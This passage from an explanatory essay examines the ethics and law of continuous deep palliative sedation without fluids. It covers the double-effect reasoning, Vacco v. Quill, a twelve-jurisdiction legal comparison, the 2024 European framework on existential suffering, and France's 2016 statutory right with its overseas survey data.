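Ruth was still drinking normally. Even healthy people seldom survive much more than two weeks without fluids, and someone as ill as Ruth may die within days. So she will lose about four of her six weeks, and possibly more than five. A drip would prevent this without waking her or bringing back her pain, though over six weeks she would also need tube feeding.

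Few sedated patients are in Ruth's position. Liu, Pope and Xu, in *Deep and Continuous Palliative Sedation Without Artificial Nutrition and Hydration*, cite the Dutch survey of deaths in 2015. Doctors had kept the patient deeply sedated for more than a week in 0.6 percent of all deaths, or about one in thirty deaths with continuous deep sedation. Most of those patients had been sedated for more than two weeks. Liu and colleagues add that researchers know few details of these cases.

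### Whether the two decisions together kill

Under many guidelines, doctors should decide about sedation and fluids separately. Someone could therefore defend what Ruth's doctor did by arguing that neither decision kills, so the two together don't kill either. On this view, sedation at the right dose is not killing because it does not shorten life, while withholding a drip only allows a patient to die, and doctors may withhold treatment that does no good.

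That conclusion doesn't follow. Before many operations, an anesthetist gives the patient a muscle relaxant that stops his breathing, and a ventilator breathes for him. If she gave the relaxant and left the ventilator off, she would kill him. Nobody would accept that she had merely relaxed his muscles and allowed him to die from lack of air.

The same reasoning applies to Ruth:

1. While she is awake, Ruth keeps herself alive by drinking.
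2. Sedation takes away her ability to drink and to ask for water.
3. Her doctor knows that she will then die of dehydration, weeks before her cancer would have killed her, unless someone gives her fluids.
4. He could give them without interfering with her relief, but he doesn't.
5. He has therefore caused her death, even though she would have lived on if he had only sedated her or only withheld the drip.

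The law professor David Orentlicher made a similar argument about American practice in *The Supreme Court and Terminal Sedation* (1997). He described sedation and the withholding of food and water as two intentional acts that together end the patient's life, and he thought that in many cases this amounts to euthanasia.

The argument does not apply to Peter, because he will not die of dehydration. Even in Ruth's case, it shows only that the doctor has caused a death he foresaw. Some killings are justified, and her doctor may have a justification, but he still needs one even if he describes his two decisions separately.

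He might appeal to double effect. The midazolam relieves Ruth while she is alive, so her death, unlike that of Cox's patient, is not the means of her relief. But double effect also rules out avoidable harm, and he can avoid this harm by giving Ruth fluids while keeping her asleep. He needs some further reason for withholding them to call her death an unavoidable side effect.

Dutch and Flemish guidelines justify withholding fluids as futile for a patient who will never wake, because living longer in that state does her no good. This is a reasonable view, though people who think life is valuable even without consciousness will reject it. But it doesn't fit well with the rest of the defense. If four more weeks of unconscious life are worth nothing to Ruth, losing them doesn't harm her, and double effect isn't needed to excuse the loss. If they are worth something to her, fluids that would preserve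 them are not futile.

A drip can also be a burden. It might cause swelling, and a patient who was less deeply asleep than she looked might feel it. For some patients these are good reasons to withhold a drip, but a doctor has to weigh them against the time the patient would lose. Even a small burden is reason enough for Peter, who would lose almost no time without a drip, but Ruth would lose at least four weeks.

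### If the patient refuses fluids

Ruth may say she does not want a drip. A competent patient can refuse any treatment, and a doctor who forced one on her would seriously wrong her. On this view, her consent justifies the sedation and her refusal justifies the lack of fluids, so her doctor has only respected two choices that were hers to make.

Because she has refused the drip, nobody may force it on her. But her doctor knows about the refusal before he starts, so it doesn't settle whether he may sedate her. Suppose a surgical patient has refused a ventilator. The anesthetist must respect that, so she must not give him the muscle relaxant, which would stop his breathing. If she gives it anyway, she kills him, even if he asked for the drug.

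Midazolam, unlike the relaxant, relieves terrible pain. This gives Ruth's doctor a much better reason for what he does, but it doesn't change what causes her death. He would be ending her life, with her consent, to give her relief she could also have had while on a drip.

Ruth could instead stop drinking while awake, which many legal systems allow. She could change her mind at any time and drink. After several days she would be close to death, and a doctor could then sedate her with little effect on when she died. She would die at about the same time as if he had sedated her at the start, but after days of pain and thirst. Enduring this would prove that she meant her refusal, but it would be kinder to check by asking her again on three separate mornings.

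Someone who thinks doctors may help Ruth in the slower way therefore has good reason to let them sedate her at once. But that means accepting that a doctor may help a patient die weeks early, and it is then hard to explain why he must do it by dehydration. Ruth gains nothing from the days she spends unconscious, and her family may find them exhausting. Opponents of euthanasia can reverse this reasoning and argue that if it is wrong to give Ruth a lethal injection, it is also wrong to sedate her without fluids, so she should have a drip or lighter sedation.

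Both positions are consistent. It is much harder to defend a ban on euthanasia while treating Ruth's sedation as ordinary palliative care.

### Why guidelines require death to be near

Most guidelines avoid the problem by reserving continuous deep sedation for patients who will soon die. Liu and colleagues quote a Massachusetts hospice protocol under which patients generally have hours to days to live. Québec's medical guidelines, like the Dutch ones, allow a life expectancy of up to two weeks, while the revised European framework sets no limit. According to Liu and colleagues, guideline writers include such limits to avoid causing death, or at least appearing to cause it.

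A limit protects patients like Ruth from dying of dehydration and their doctors from suspicion of killing them. It also protects a patient's chance of regaining conscious life, since six weeks may be long enough for radiotherapy to ease Ruth's pain. This second purpose makes sense even to people who see no value in unconscious life.

Two weeks is too long if the aim is to prevent death from dehydration, because a healthy person survives roughly that long without water. A dying patient may survive only three or four days. If Helen would live for ten days with fluids but dies on the fifth day without them, she loses half her remaining life even though her doctor followed the Dutch rule.

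Doctors also can't predict survival accurately enough to apply such a rule, because their forecasts become very unreliable beyond three or four days. A doctor who expects Helen to live for ten days may be wrong by weeks. If he withholds fluids, he will never find out, because dehydration will make his forecast look correct.

A stricter rule would allow continuous deep sedation without fluids only in the last three or four days, or only once the patient has stopped drinking of her own accord. Drinking less than about 300 ml a day, roughly a large cup of tea, is the most reliable sign that death is near. Peter would qualify, but Helen would not if she still drinks several cups a day. She might have to endure more choking before her doctors could give her the sedation she wants.

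But a stricter rule could address the danger directly without limiting sedation itself. The American Academy of Hospice and Palliative Medicine accepts palliative sedation only where doctors do not expect it to shorten the patient's life. Helen's sedation could meet that test if she accepted a drip for as long as she would otherwise have been drinking. Her doctors could also try sedation light enough for her to wake and drink, or sedate her only at night.

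### *Vacco v. Quill*

American courts considered sedation without fluids in *Vacco v. Quill*, a case about assisted suicide that the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1997. Timothy Quill, the critic of double effect, was one of three New York doctors who brought the lawsuit. New York allowed a dying patient to have her ventilator switched off, but made it a crime for a doctor to help a patient kill herself. Quill and his colleagues argued that this violated the constitutional requirement to treat like cases alike, because both patients wanted to hasten their deaths and only the one on a ventilator could legally do so.

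An appeals court agreed with the doctors, but all nine Supreme Court justices upheld the ban. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for five of them, relied on causation and intent. He reasoned that a patient who refuses a ventilator dies of her disease, while one who swallows a lethal drug dies of the drug. A doctor who withdraws treatment, or gives a painkiller that may hasten death, may intend only to respect the patient's wishes or ease her pain, but a doctor who assists a suicide must intend above all "that the patient be made dead". Rehnquist quoted another judge's remark that General Eisenhower knew the Normandy landings would kill many of his soldiers, though their deaths were not his purpose.

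Quill's side had objected that New York already allowed something very similar: terminal sedation, then the usual name for deep sedation until death. They described it as putting a patient into a barbiturate coma and then starving her to death. Rehnquist answered in a footnote that a state may permit palliative care with the foreseen but unintended "double effect" of hastening death. He did not explain how this applied to the charge that doctors withheld food and fluids.

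His reasoning about causation applies poorly to Ruth, who needs a drip only because her doctor has sedated her, whereas a patient whose lungs have failed needs a ventilator because of her disease. His reasoning about intent applies better, since Ruth's doctor may want only to stop her pain. In *The Double Life of Double Effect*, McIntyre (2004) points out that the majority simply assumed double effect explains why terminal sedation is permissible. She distinguishes the traditional doctrine from other reasons for saying that someone did not intend a result.

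At the oral argument, New York's attorney general, Dennis Vacco, had objected to the name. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript, he said doctors call the practice "sedation in the imminently dying", which describes Peter's case but not Ruth's. Rehnquist's footnote doesn't limit the practice to patients who are imminently dying.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing separately, noted that both sides agreed the law already allowed a dying patient in great pain to obtain relief from a doctor "even to the point of causing unconsciousness and hastening death". She therefore saw no need to decide whether suffering patients have a constitutional interest in controlling how they die. Justice John Paul Stevens, also writing separately, thought terminal sedation showed that the supposed differences in causation and intent were "illusory", because doctors gave it even when it would clearly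 hasten death. He attributed those deaths to heavy doses of sedatives, but the later cohort studies make that unlikely when doses are carefully adjusted. His argument would have been stronger if he had based it on the lack of artificial fluids.

Rehnquist conceded in reply that the intentions might not differ in every case. New York did not have to prove that they did, because the Court found no fundamental right at stake and the state therefore needed only a rational basis for its distinction. The decision allows a state to ban assisted suicide while permitting sedation that hastens death, but it doesn't establish that the two are morally different.

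Orentlicher thought the outcome was worse than a right to assisted suicide. Opponents of assisted suicide had warned of abuse, and the Court had taken this danger seriously. He argued that by accepting terminal sedation, the Court implied that doctors could be trusted with a practice that puts patients at greater risk. A patient who takes a lethal drug herself can put it down at the last moment, but an unconscious patient can't object. One could reply that limiting sedation to refractory suffering near death leaves less room for abuse, provided doctors keep to that limit.

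### The law in twelve jurisdictions

Liu and colleagues asked legal and medical experts how their jurisdictions treat continuous deep sedation without artificial nutrition and hydration. They sorted cases into those where the combination will not hasten death, those where it might, and those where it certainly will. Peter's sedation will not hasten his death. Helen's might hasten hers, because a frail patient can die of dehydration within days and nobody knows exactly how long she would otherwise live. Ruth's will certainly hasten hers, as would the same treatment for a patient with Huntington's disease who has years to live.

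In all twelve jurisdictions, sedation that will not or only might hasten death was lawful or probably lawful. The experts' answers differed on sedation that is certain to hasten it. As the law stood in late 2024, they were:

| Jurisdiction | Lawful if certain to hasten death? | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| France | No | The patient must be close to death |
| Germany | No | A doctor may not aim at death, even on request |
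| India | Probably not | Knowingly causing death can be murder |
| Ireland | Probably not | It resembles assisted suicide, which is a crime |
| Belgium | Unclear | The law treats foreseeing a death like intending it, but necessity may be a defense |
| Canada | Unclear | Courts have not settled whether double effect is a defense |
| England and Wales | Unclear | Patients may refuse fluids, but euthanasia is murder |
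| Australia | Probably | Some states protect palliative care that hastens death |
| Colombia | Probably | The patient must have refractory symptoms |
| Netherlands | Yes, as euthanasia | The doctor must follow the euthanasia procedure |
| Switzerland | Yes | The doctor's main aim must be relief |
| United States | Generally yes | The doctor must not intend death |

Some of these answers are less definite than they look. The German experts based their answer on cases in which the doctor intends to cause death, but German courts allow treatment that shortens life as a side effect if the patient consents. Liu and colleagues count the Netherlands among five permissive jurisdictions, but a Dutch doctor could not sedate Ruth without fluids as ordinary palliative care. In the United States, sedating Ruth this way might be legal, but she might still find no doctor willing to do it, because professional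 guidelines restrict deep sedation to patients near death.

Québec's law gives dying patients a right to continuous palliative sedation, but it defines palliative care as care that neither delays nor hastens death. Read literally, the law covers Peter, but it is unclear whether it covers Helen. Québec's doctors nevertheless sedate patients with up to two weeks to live, and Liu and colleagues think most Canadian clinicians do not distinguish sedation that might hasten death from sedation that will not.

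Even where the law is strict, prosecutors would find it hard to prove that a patient died of dehydration rather than the disease. In 2003, Dutch authorities held the doctor Peter Vencken for nine days on suspicion of ending a dying man's life by sedation. The courts acquitted him, and the appeal court found no causal link between his drugs and the death. He later received compensation for his detention. Liu and colleagues cite the case once as an example of sedation that does not hasten death, and elsewhere as one that might have or certainly did. Legal scholars could not classify the case consistently even after two courts had examined it, and a doctor at the bedside will often find such judgments harder.

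Liu and colleagues worry that unclear law could let doctors perform something close to euthanasia without its safeguards. In Belgium, for example, doctors must report euthanasia to a national commission, but they may regard sedation without fluids as ordinary care and not report it. Liu and colleagues suggest applying the rules for aid in dying to sedation that is certain to hasten death, and the rules for morphine to sedation that only might. Where aid in dying is legal, Ruth would then have to meet its conditions, while Helen's doctors could proceed as they do when they raise her morphine.

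## The 2024 European framework: existential suffering and no limit on life expectancy

The EAPC's revised framework sets no limit on life expectancy, unlike guidelines that reserve continuous deep sedation for people close to death. It also counts existential suffering as a possible reason for sedation. Together, these changes could make sedation available to people who have little pain and months to live.

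Helen's request would be harder to judge if her suffering were existential. Suppose morphine has settled her breathing and she has about ten days left, but she cannot bear having her daughter wash and feed her, sees no point in her remaining days, and asks to sleep through them.

### How the experts voted

The first framework, *European Association for Palliative Care (EAPC) recommended framework* (Cherny and Radbruch, 2009), was based on existing guidelines, the literature and peer review. Surges and colleagues revised it using a Delphi process, in which experts vote anonymously on draft statements, researchers rewrite the statements in response to comments, and the experts vote again.

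The researchers invited 193 people to take part, and 91 from 28 countries agreed. Of these, 66 completed the first round in spring 2021 and 59 completed the second that winter. The first-round voters included 41 physicians and six ethicists, but only two psychologists or psychotherapists and one social worker.

There were 42 statements, and each needed about 80 percent agreement to pass. Four fell short in the first round, all of them about when to sedate or how. The researchers rewrote these and 12 others, and every statement had passed by the end of the second round. The votes that matter most for Helen were:

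| Statement | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Existential distress can be refractory | 84.8% | No second vote |
| Clinician and patient judge refractoriness together | 83.3% | No second vote |
| List of situations in which doctors may use sedation | 78.5% | 84.2% |
| Intermittent sedation can be appropriate early in an illness | 76.5% | 86.2% |
| If distress is mainly existential, try intermittent sedation first | 77% | 83% |
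| Existential distress counts as refractory only after a comprehensive expert assessment | 90.7% | 95% |

The statement about trying intermittent sedation first ended with the lowest agreement of all 42 statements. In 2009 the EAPC had recommended a first period of 6 to 24 hours. The first draft of the revision changed this to 24 to 48 hours, and in the final version the patient and doctor decide the interval. About fifty people agreed with the statement in each round, so the percentage agreeing may have risen partly because some people who had not agreed dropped out.

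The percentages are also an imperfect measure of expert support for palliative sedation for existential suffering. The statement applies only "when palliative sedation is appropriate to the situation", so an expert who thinks it almost never is could still have voted yes. More than half of those invited did not take part, and opponents of the practice may have been less willing to help write guidance on it.

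### What changed from 2009

The 2009 framework already advised doctors to use the lowest level of sedation that brought relief. Nathan Cherny, who co-wrote the 2009 framework, notes in a commentary for the European Association for Palliative Care (EAPC) that the revision makes this principle of proportionality part of the definition of palliative sedation. Terminal anesthesia therefore falls outside the EAPC's definition.

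**Existential suffering.** The earlier framework allowed doctors to consider sedation for existential distress but said there was "no consensus" on whether it was appropriate, according to a passage quoted in *Physician-assisted suicide, euthanasia and palliative sedation*. The revision uses the single term "suffering" for physical symptoms, psychological symptoms and existential distress. It also drops a sentence that limited sedation for existential distress to patients in advanced stages of illness. These changes partly brought the EAPC into line with national practice. *Review of European Guidelines on Palliative Sedation* (Surges, 2022) found that most of nine European guidelines already accepted psychological or existential distress as at least part of a reason to sedate.

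The panel voted on a definition that referred to "terminally ill patients". The researchers later edited this to patients with "life-limiting disease", based on the experts' comments, and did not hold a second vote. Surges and colleagues justify setting no limit on life expectancy on the grounds that the suffering must be refractory, the sedation must be proportional, and doctors must decide about fluids separately.

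Under the first principle, life expectancy still matters indirectly, because a patient further from death has time to try slower treatments and will find it harder to qualify for sedation. The third principle is weaker, because making the decisions separately would not protect Ruth from dying of dehydration. Surges and colleagues say that continuous deep sedation generally belongs in the final stages of life, but the panel could not agree on when those stages begin.

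The 2009 version of the framework had not made clear that clinicians judge whether suffering is untreatable and patients judge whether it is intolerable. Juth and colleagues had asked why clinicians should decide whether relief is adequate when the patient is the one who feels it. They had also asked whether doctors must have tried every treatment or only offered it.

*Neue Empfehlungen zur palliativen Sedierung* (Surges, Brunsch and colleagues, 2024), an article for German doctors, gives a partial answer. The doctor works out which treatments remain, how long they would take and what harm they might do, and the patient says which of them she could still bear to try. Helen can therefore rule out a treatment as too burdensome, but it is less clear what happens if she refuses to talk to a psychologist, which would take an hour. If her refusal were enough, she could make almost any suffering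 count as refractory, and the doctor's assessment would matter little.

### Why existential suffering calls for more caution

Surges and colleagues give several reasons for treating psychological and existential distress differently from other suffering. It can change quickly and differently from person to person, and people sometimes adapt to losses they had thought unbearable, so it is hard to say that nothing will help. Helen may mind being washed less on Thursday than she did on Monday, whereas a tumor blocking her airway will not get better by itself.

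Other treatments for existential distress also have few adverse effects. Helen has good reason to refuse an operation that has a one in five chance of working and could leave her in more pain, but she loses little by trying a series of talks with a chaplain that has the same chance. So breathlessness may count as refractory while existential distress, with the same chance of relief, is still worth treating.

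Finally, existential distress can occur even when the body is not failing. Severe breathlessness from lung cancer usually comes late in the illness, but a person can lose all sense of purpose on the day of diagnosis. Such a patient would lose far more conscious life to continuous deep sedation than Helen would.

The reasons concern how confidently anyone can call existential suffering untreatable and how much the patient could lose if that judgment is wrong. They do not imply that the suffering is milder or less real.

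### Whether it is a reason to sedate

The physician Eric Cassell and the bioethicist Ben Rich reject the division between physical and existential suffering, arguing that suffering afflicts persons, not bodies. Helen's fear of suffocating makes her breathing worse, and her breathlessness makes her more afraid. A doctor allowed to treat only the physical part has to separate two things that she feels as one.

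Clinical data give them some support. According to the German article by Surges and colleagues, most sedated patients have a cluster of problems, which includes psychological or existential suffering in 10 to 48 percent of cases. Such suffering is rarely the only reason for sedation. A rule that excluded it would therefore mostly affect mixed cases, where the rule is hardest to apply.

Sulmasy and the ethicist Lynn Jansen reply that the two kinds of suffering can interact and still be different. Disease causes bone pain directly, but it causes loneliness or a sense of worthlessness only indirectly, through what the illness means to the patient. This distinction is sound, and it helps a doctor decide whether a patient needs morphine or a visit from an estranged brother. But it does not settle what to do if the brother refuses to come, because suffering that disease causes indirectly can be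 just as severe and as hard to relieve.

Supporters also argue that the patient is the best judge of her own suffering. Juth and colleagues conclude that her judgment should guide the decision unless someone can give a reason to rely on another person's. There is such a reason when the question is whether her suffering can be treated. Helen knows better than anyone how bad she feels today, but a nurse who has cared for hundreds of dying patients may know more about how Helen is likely to feel next week.

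*Reframing sedation for existential suffering* (Correa-Morales, Mantilla-Manoslava and Julià-Torras, 2026) argues that doctors often confuse unbearable suffering with untreatable suffering. It gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who treats a patient's acute pain with gabapentin, which takes time to work, finds her still in pain the next day, and sedates her. Most clinicians would call this unacceptable, but the paper suggests that something similar happens with existential suffering. In *Bridging theory-practice gaps in sedation for existential suffering* (2026), Moura, a specialist nurse, writes that nurses often see treatments other than sedation help after a delay.

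Good evidence supports some of those treatments. *Existential suffering as an indication for palliative sedation* (Thomas, Kulikowksi and colleagues, 2024), which Sulmasy co-wrote in reply to the revised framework, cites randomized trials of several psychotherapies. Therapy centered on meaning improved spiritual well-being and reduced the desire for a hastened death, and dignity therapy improved patients' quality of life and sense of dignity. Thomas and colleagues also point out that an earlier review found 56 definitions of existential suffering, and that there is no agreed scale for measuring it. Two doctors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about Helen without either making an identifiable mistake.

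Psychotherapy may work too slowly for someone with ten days to live. Correa-Morales and colleagues want doctors to try faster treatments, including ketamine, psilocybin and magnetic stimulation of the brain. They acknowledge that most of the trials took place outside palliative care, and Thomas and colleagues want larger studies before doctors use ketamine or psychedelics for this purpose. The EAPC framework allows intermittent sedation while a patient waits for another treatment to work, although Correa-Morales and colleagues say that no guideline considers sedation as a bridge to slower treatments.

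The American Medical Association's ethical guidance is stricter. It allows sedation to unconsciousness for refractory clinical symptoms in the final stages of a terminal illness, but not for existential suffering arising from "death anxiety, isolation, or loss of control". Doctors should respond to that with social, psychological or spiritual support. In the Association's resolution *Addressing Existential Suffering in End-of-Life Care* (2019), delegates from Minnesota accepted this ban but objected that the guidance left out drugs and other clinical treatments that might help. Because the ban concerns unconsciousness, it does not clearly rule out light sedation, which might be enough for Helen.

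Another objection is that existential suffering is not an illness. Gabl, Feichtner and Weixler (2024), in *Sedation indicated?*, regard it as part of being human and think patients can sometimes transform it by changing what they value. They quote the philosopher Govert den Hartogh, who thinks it would often be more pathological for a dying person not to be sad. This is a good reason not to treat every sorrow with a drug, but doctors relieve the pain of a broken leg even though that pain is also a normal response.

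Gabl and colleagues are more convincing about the staff. Caregivers can absorb a patient's despair and may then want to make it disappear. In an Austrian survey they cite, teams under this strain asked more often for sedation or psychiatric drugs and spent less time with patients. Other research found that doctors with more burnout were more likely to choose continuous deep sedation. Guité-Verret, Boivin and colleagues (2024) studied Canadian palliative care clinicians in *Continuous palliative sedation until death* and similarly concluded that treatment of existential suffering may depend more on clinicians' beliefs and tolerance than on knowledge or guidelines. If so, whether patients with the same suffering are sedated will sometimes depend on how much of it their doctor can bear to watch.

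*Palliative Sedation for Existential Suffering*, an essay in the Christian bioethics journal Dignitas, makes the religious objection that sedation fails to take the suffering seriously. On this view, a dying person who fears judgment or is ashamed of how she treated her brother has a real problem. She may need to repent, make peace with him or be reconciled with God, and she cannot do any of these while unconscious. The essay adds that doctors are not trained to handle such problems, and that under the Hippocratic Oath they should leave to others any work they are not qualified to do.

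This is a serious argument against sedating Helen before anyone has asked what troubles her. It is weaker if she has already seen a chaplain and made her peace but still finds each day unbearable. Sedation also does not imply that life has no objective meaning, although the essay claims it does. A believer may be too exhausted to pray and need a night's sleep first. Pius XII accepted anguish and morbid depression as medical reasons for anesthesia, provided the patient had met her duties.

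### Questioning a request without refusing it

If Helen asks for continuous sedation, her doctor can explain that it would probably end her conversations, and ask what she finds hardest, before agreeing or refusing. If the hardest thing is being washed by her daughter, a nurse could wash her instead. He also needs to find out whether she is depressed, since depression may respond to treatment.

A palliative care expert then has to consider the psychological, social and spiritual sides of her distress and, if necessary, call in a psychologist, chaplain or social worker. The 2009 framework required repeated assessment by clinicians who had built a relationship with the patient, and trials of standard treatments for anxiety, depression and existential distress. The revised statement requires only a "comprehensive assessment", which could take one afternoon. That makes sense for a patient with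 days to live but gives less protection to one whose distress might lift in a month.

The framework only recommends consulting specialists when the team is unsure. Some panelists wanted consultation to be compulsory before any sedation, but others objected that this would penalize patients in areas with few specialists. Both sides had a point. If the nearest psychologist can't come for two weeks, requiring her opinion amounts to refusing Helen's request.

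If the distress still seems refractory, the doctor offers intermittent sedation with an agreed time for waking. Helen might sleep from Monday evening until Tuesday evening. Sometimes this break is enough, and she may wake feeling able to go on. If she feels no better, her doctor has somewhat more reason to believe her distress is lasting, and she can ask to sleep again. The German article advises an ethics consultation before continuous deep sedation for existential suffering.

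Planned waking is a better test of a request for sedation when death is near. One day is a tenth of the time Helen has left, but less than one percent of six months, and a patient with six months to live has far more time for their despair to change. The 2009 framework called for repeated trials of intermittent sedation before continuous sedation, which would still be sensible for patients with a long time to live.

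The German article describes Mrs. S., an 81-year-old woman whose doctors had expected her to live about six months. Her breast cancer had led to damage in the part of the brain that controls movement and balance, and the slightest movement made her vomit. She was not depressed and could decide for herself. She repeatedly said that she wanted to die, stopped eating and drinking, and asked for sedation. Ten people, including a psychologist specializing in cancer, a social worker and an ethicist, discussed her case and found that she had both refractory physical symptoms and existential suffering.

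The team agreed with her on 24 hours of sedation, then paused the midazolam. She asked them to resume it and died two days later. The team had considered her life expectancy in choosing the form of sedation, but not in deciding whether to sedate her. A two-week limit on life expectancy would have done little to protect her, because her refusal of fluids had already brought her life expectancy within that limit. The pause gave her a chance to change her mind and drink while that could still have given her months more to live.

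## The French right to continuous deep sedation until death

In France, a patient who meets certain conditions has a legal right to continuous deep sedation until death. The European framework, by contrast, is guidance, and the doctors who agreed with Mrs. S. on 24 hours of sedation could have chosen another plan. The Claeys-Leonetti law of February 2, 2016, created the French right. No other country has such explicit provisions, according to *Deep and continuous sedation until death in the French overseas departments*, though Québec's law creates a similar right.

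### Who may ask

The patient must have a serious and incurable illness. In the English version published by French Business Law, she asks to avoid all suffering and "unreasonable obstinacy", the French legal term for treatment that is useless or does nothing except keep her alive. Doctors then provide deep sedation until death, together with pain relief, in two situations:

- Her illness threatens her life in the short term, and treatment does not relieve her suffering.
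- She decides to stop a treatment, which threatens her life in the short term and is likely to make her suffer unbearably.

Helen's choking could qualify her under the first rule. The law does not define "short term", so she may have to wait if her doctors take it to mean a few days rather than ten.

The second rule applies to someone like Karim, an invented 50-year-old patient whose disease has paralyzed his breathing muscles. He could live for years on a ventilator, but he wants it switched off. He is not in pain when he asks, but without the machine he would suffocate while awake, so his doctors sedate him first. Parlons fin de vie (2026), the national information center on the end of life, explains that doctors stop life support only once the patient is sedated and calm.

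If a patient cannot express his wishes and a doctor stops his life support because continuing it would be unreasonable obstinacy, the doctor must sedate him deeply until death, according to the statutory text reproduced by EBMFrance. The patient can rule this out beforehand in an advance directive. An unconscious patient can also obtain sedation through a directive or a "trusted person" he has chosen to speak for him. Minors qualify with their parents' consent, as Le Quotidien du médecin reported in *La HAS trace les contours de la sédation profonde et continue* (2018).

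Before starting sedation, the doctor must carry out a "collegial procedure", in which he discusses the case with everyone involved in the patient's care and with an outside physician who acts as a consultant. The Conseil national de l'Ordre des médecins' *Article 37-3 (article R.4127-37-3 du code de la santé publique)*, part of the medical profession's code of ethics, limits the procedure's purpose to verifying that the legal conditions are met. Whether the doctor agrees or refuses, he must record his reasons and tell the patient what they are.

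The law also ties sedation to stopping all life-sustaining treatment. In its 2018 guide, the national health authority, the Haute Autorité de Santé (HAS), includes artificial fluids and feeding in that treatment. The rule prevents a drip or a ventilator from prolonging a sleep that the patient wanted to end in death, but as written it also means that Helen cannot have this form of sedation and keep a drip.

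### A right to deep sedation and a last resort

In proportional sedation, Helen's doctor stops raising the dose when she dozes and the choking has stopped. Under the HAS guide, he also raises midazolam in steps, but aims for deep sedation, −4 to −5 on the scale. Her right includes this depth of sedation, so it resembles terminal anesthesia, although Takla and colleagues would offer anesthesia to dying patients whose suffering other treatments could still relieve.

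Midazolam is the first drug in both the French guidelines and the revised European framework, and the overseas study describes the two as consistent. But the European framework recommends starting with light sedation except in emergencies, and it does not make stopping fluids automatic.

The two approaches would be more similar if light sedation counted as a treatment. Helen's suffering would then be refractory only if light sedation had failed, and the French right would itself become a last resort. The statute requires suffering "refractory to treatment" but leaves open whether light sedation counts as one. Doctors can also offer lighter sedation without using the 2016 right.

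The two approaches hardly differ for Karim. Nobody would switch off his ventilator and wait to see how badly he suffocated before adjusting the dose, and even the European framework makes an exception for suffocation. The disagreement is mostly about patients like Helen, who might be comfortable while half awake.

The right to deep sedation protects a patient from a doctor who thinks she ought to stay awake. To refuse, he has to show that she fails a legal condition, whereas a doctor applying proportionality can tell her that she is already comfortable enough. But she may ask for deep sedation because nobody has told her about lighter sedation, and so give up conversations she would have enjoyed. A doctor can prevent this by explaining both options before the collegial procedure begins.

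### What doctors did in the overseas departments

The overseas study is the first to describe this sedation in a general French population, including people who died at home. The researchers sent 8,730 questionnaires to doctors who had signed death certificates in Réunion, Guadeloupe, Martinique and French Guiana between March 2020 and February 2021, and received 1,815 back. Of the 1,082 non-sudden deaths reported, 128 (11.8 percent) followed continuous deep sedation. The share is 11.0 percent when the answers are weighted to match all deaths in the four departments.

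Doctors did not always use the term correctly, so two physicians on the research team read the relevant questionnaires independently and judged how likely each case was to be genuine. They counted those they considered at least probable.

Doctors discussed the decision with another physician in 79 percent of the sedation cases and with the patient's partner or family in 66 percent. Only 37 percent of the doctors reported carrying out the collegial procedure that the law requires. Some may have thought an informal conversation was enough. Others may not have known that the researchers would classify their case as continuous deep sedation, and so had no reason to report the procedure. Even so, the safeguard consists of discussion between doctors, and it is a poor result that about one patient in five was sedated without any on record.

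The questionnaire also asked what doctors had thought about the effect on survival. They could give more than one answer:

| What the doctor reported | Share of sedated patients |
|---|---|
| Wanted to remove the patient's perception of unbearable suffering | 55% |
| Knew that it might hasten death | 50% |
| Had no concern that it might hasten death | 31% |
| Knew that it would not hasten death | 20% |
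| Expressly intended to hasten death | 2% |

The last row represents four patients, and its percentage is close to the 3 percent in the Flemish survey of 2007. The study did not measure whether the 50 percent who thought they might hasten death were right. Some may have been thinking of the ventilator or drip they were stopping rather than the midazolam.

The researchers see these answers as an illustration of double effect. That description fits the risk to life, which most doctors accepted but did not want, better than the loss of consciousness, which many wanted.

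Practice also departed from the guide. Artificial hydration continued until death in 59 percent of sedated patients, perhaps because relatives feared that the patient would die of thirst. About one patient in seven seems to have received no benzodiazepine or other sedative, so some doctors may have relied on morphine alone, which the European guidance forbids. Reduced consciousness lasted a few hours in 46 percent of cases, a few days in 28 percent, and a few weeks in 18 percent, and the last figure is hard to reconcile with a short-term threat to life. But the question covered any drug that dulled awareness, so those weeks may include earlier drowsiness from painkillers.

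Patients who received deep sedation were younger than those who did not, with 5 percent aged 90 or older compared with 26 percent. They were more likely to die in a hospital or clinic (77 against 45 percent) and less likely to die at home (17 against 46 percent). The researchers want better access for old people and for those at home, where sedation requires a team on call day and night. But they had no information about symptoms, so they could not tell how many of the patients who went without sedation had needed it.

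About four in five questionnaires were not returned, and the survey covered the first year of the pandemic. Its results may also not apply to mainland France, where fewer people die at home.

### The missing national figures

No comparable figure exists for the mainland. In the studies that the overseas researchers reviewed, the figures range from 0.5 percent of all deaths to 60 percent of intensive care patients whose doctors had decided to withdraw life support. These groups of patients differ too much for an average to be meaningful. Two of the studies of how doctors decide and which drugs they use had only 22 and 51 patients.

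Parliament had the same problem when it evaluated the 2016 law. The deputy Didier Martin (2024) reported in *Amendement no CS1968* that the evaluation had found no consolidated data on deep and continuous sedation. He proposed that hospitals record each case in their national information system. A committee adopted his amendment in May 2024, after rejecting a similar one by Panifous, Colombani and de Courson (2024), *Amendement no CS743*. The bill lapsed when the president dissolved the National Assembly the following month. Neither of the 2026 end-of-life laws contains the measure, and the number of people who use the right is still unknown.

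### How people judged the 2016 law

Supporters saw the law as a way to promise people a painless death while keeping the ban on euthanasia. Karim's case is their best one. He already had the right to refuse his ventilator, and the law ensured that refusing it would not make his last hour terrifying.

Opponents called this sedation euthanasia in disguise, because the doctor makes the patient unconscious, stops life-sustaining treatment and waits for her to die. Whether the charge fits depends on how long she would otherwise have lived. It would fit Ruth, who has six weeks to live, but not Peter, who has two days. However, the law does not entitle Ruth to this sedation, because her death is not close enough and, as she eats and drinks normally, she has no life-sustaining treatment to stop.

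Oddly, the limit excludes Ruth but not a patient with the same cancer, pain and six weeks to live who depends on tube feeding. That patient can refuse the tube, which brings her death close, and then qualify for deep sedation. Ruth cannot do this, only because she can still swallow. Opponents can fairly say that the tube-fed patient has found a slow way to have her life ended. Defenders can answer that she was always free to refuse the tube, and that letting her starve while awake would be cruel.

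Other critics complained that patients seldom got what the law had promised. The missing statistics make this hard to test, but palliative care was scarce in places. *Lois sur la fin de vie* (Lombard, 2026) cites a 2023 report by the national audit office that found the worst gaps in home care and in nursing homes, where a quarter of French people spend their last days. A right to midazolam is of little use to patients whose doctors have never used it, and at the pace of that time, training every established general practitioner in palliative care would have taken more than a century.

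### The two laws of 2026

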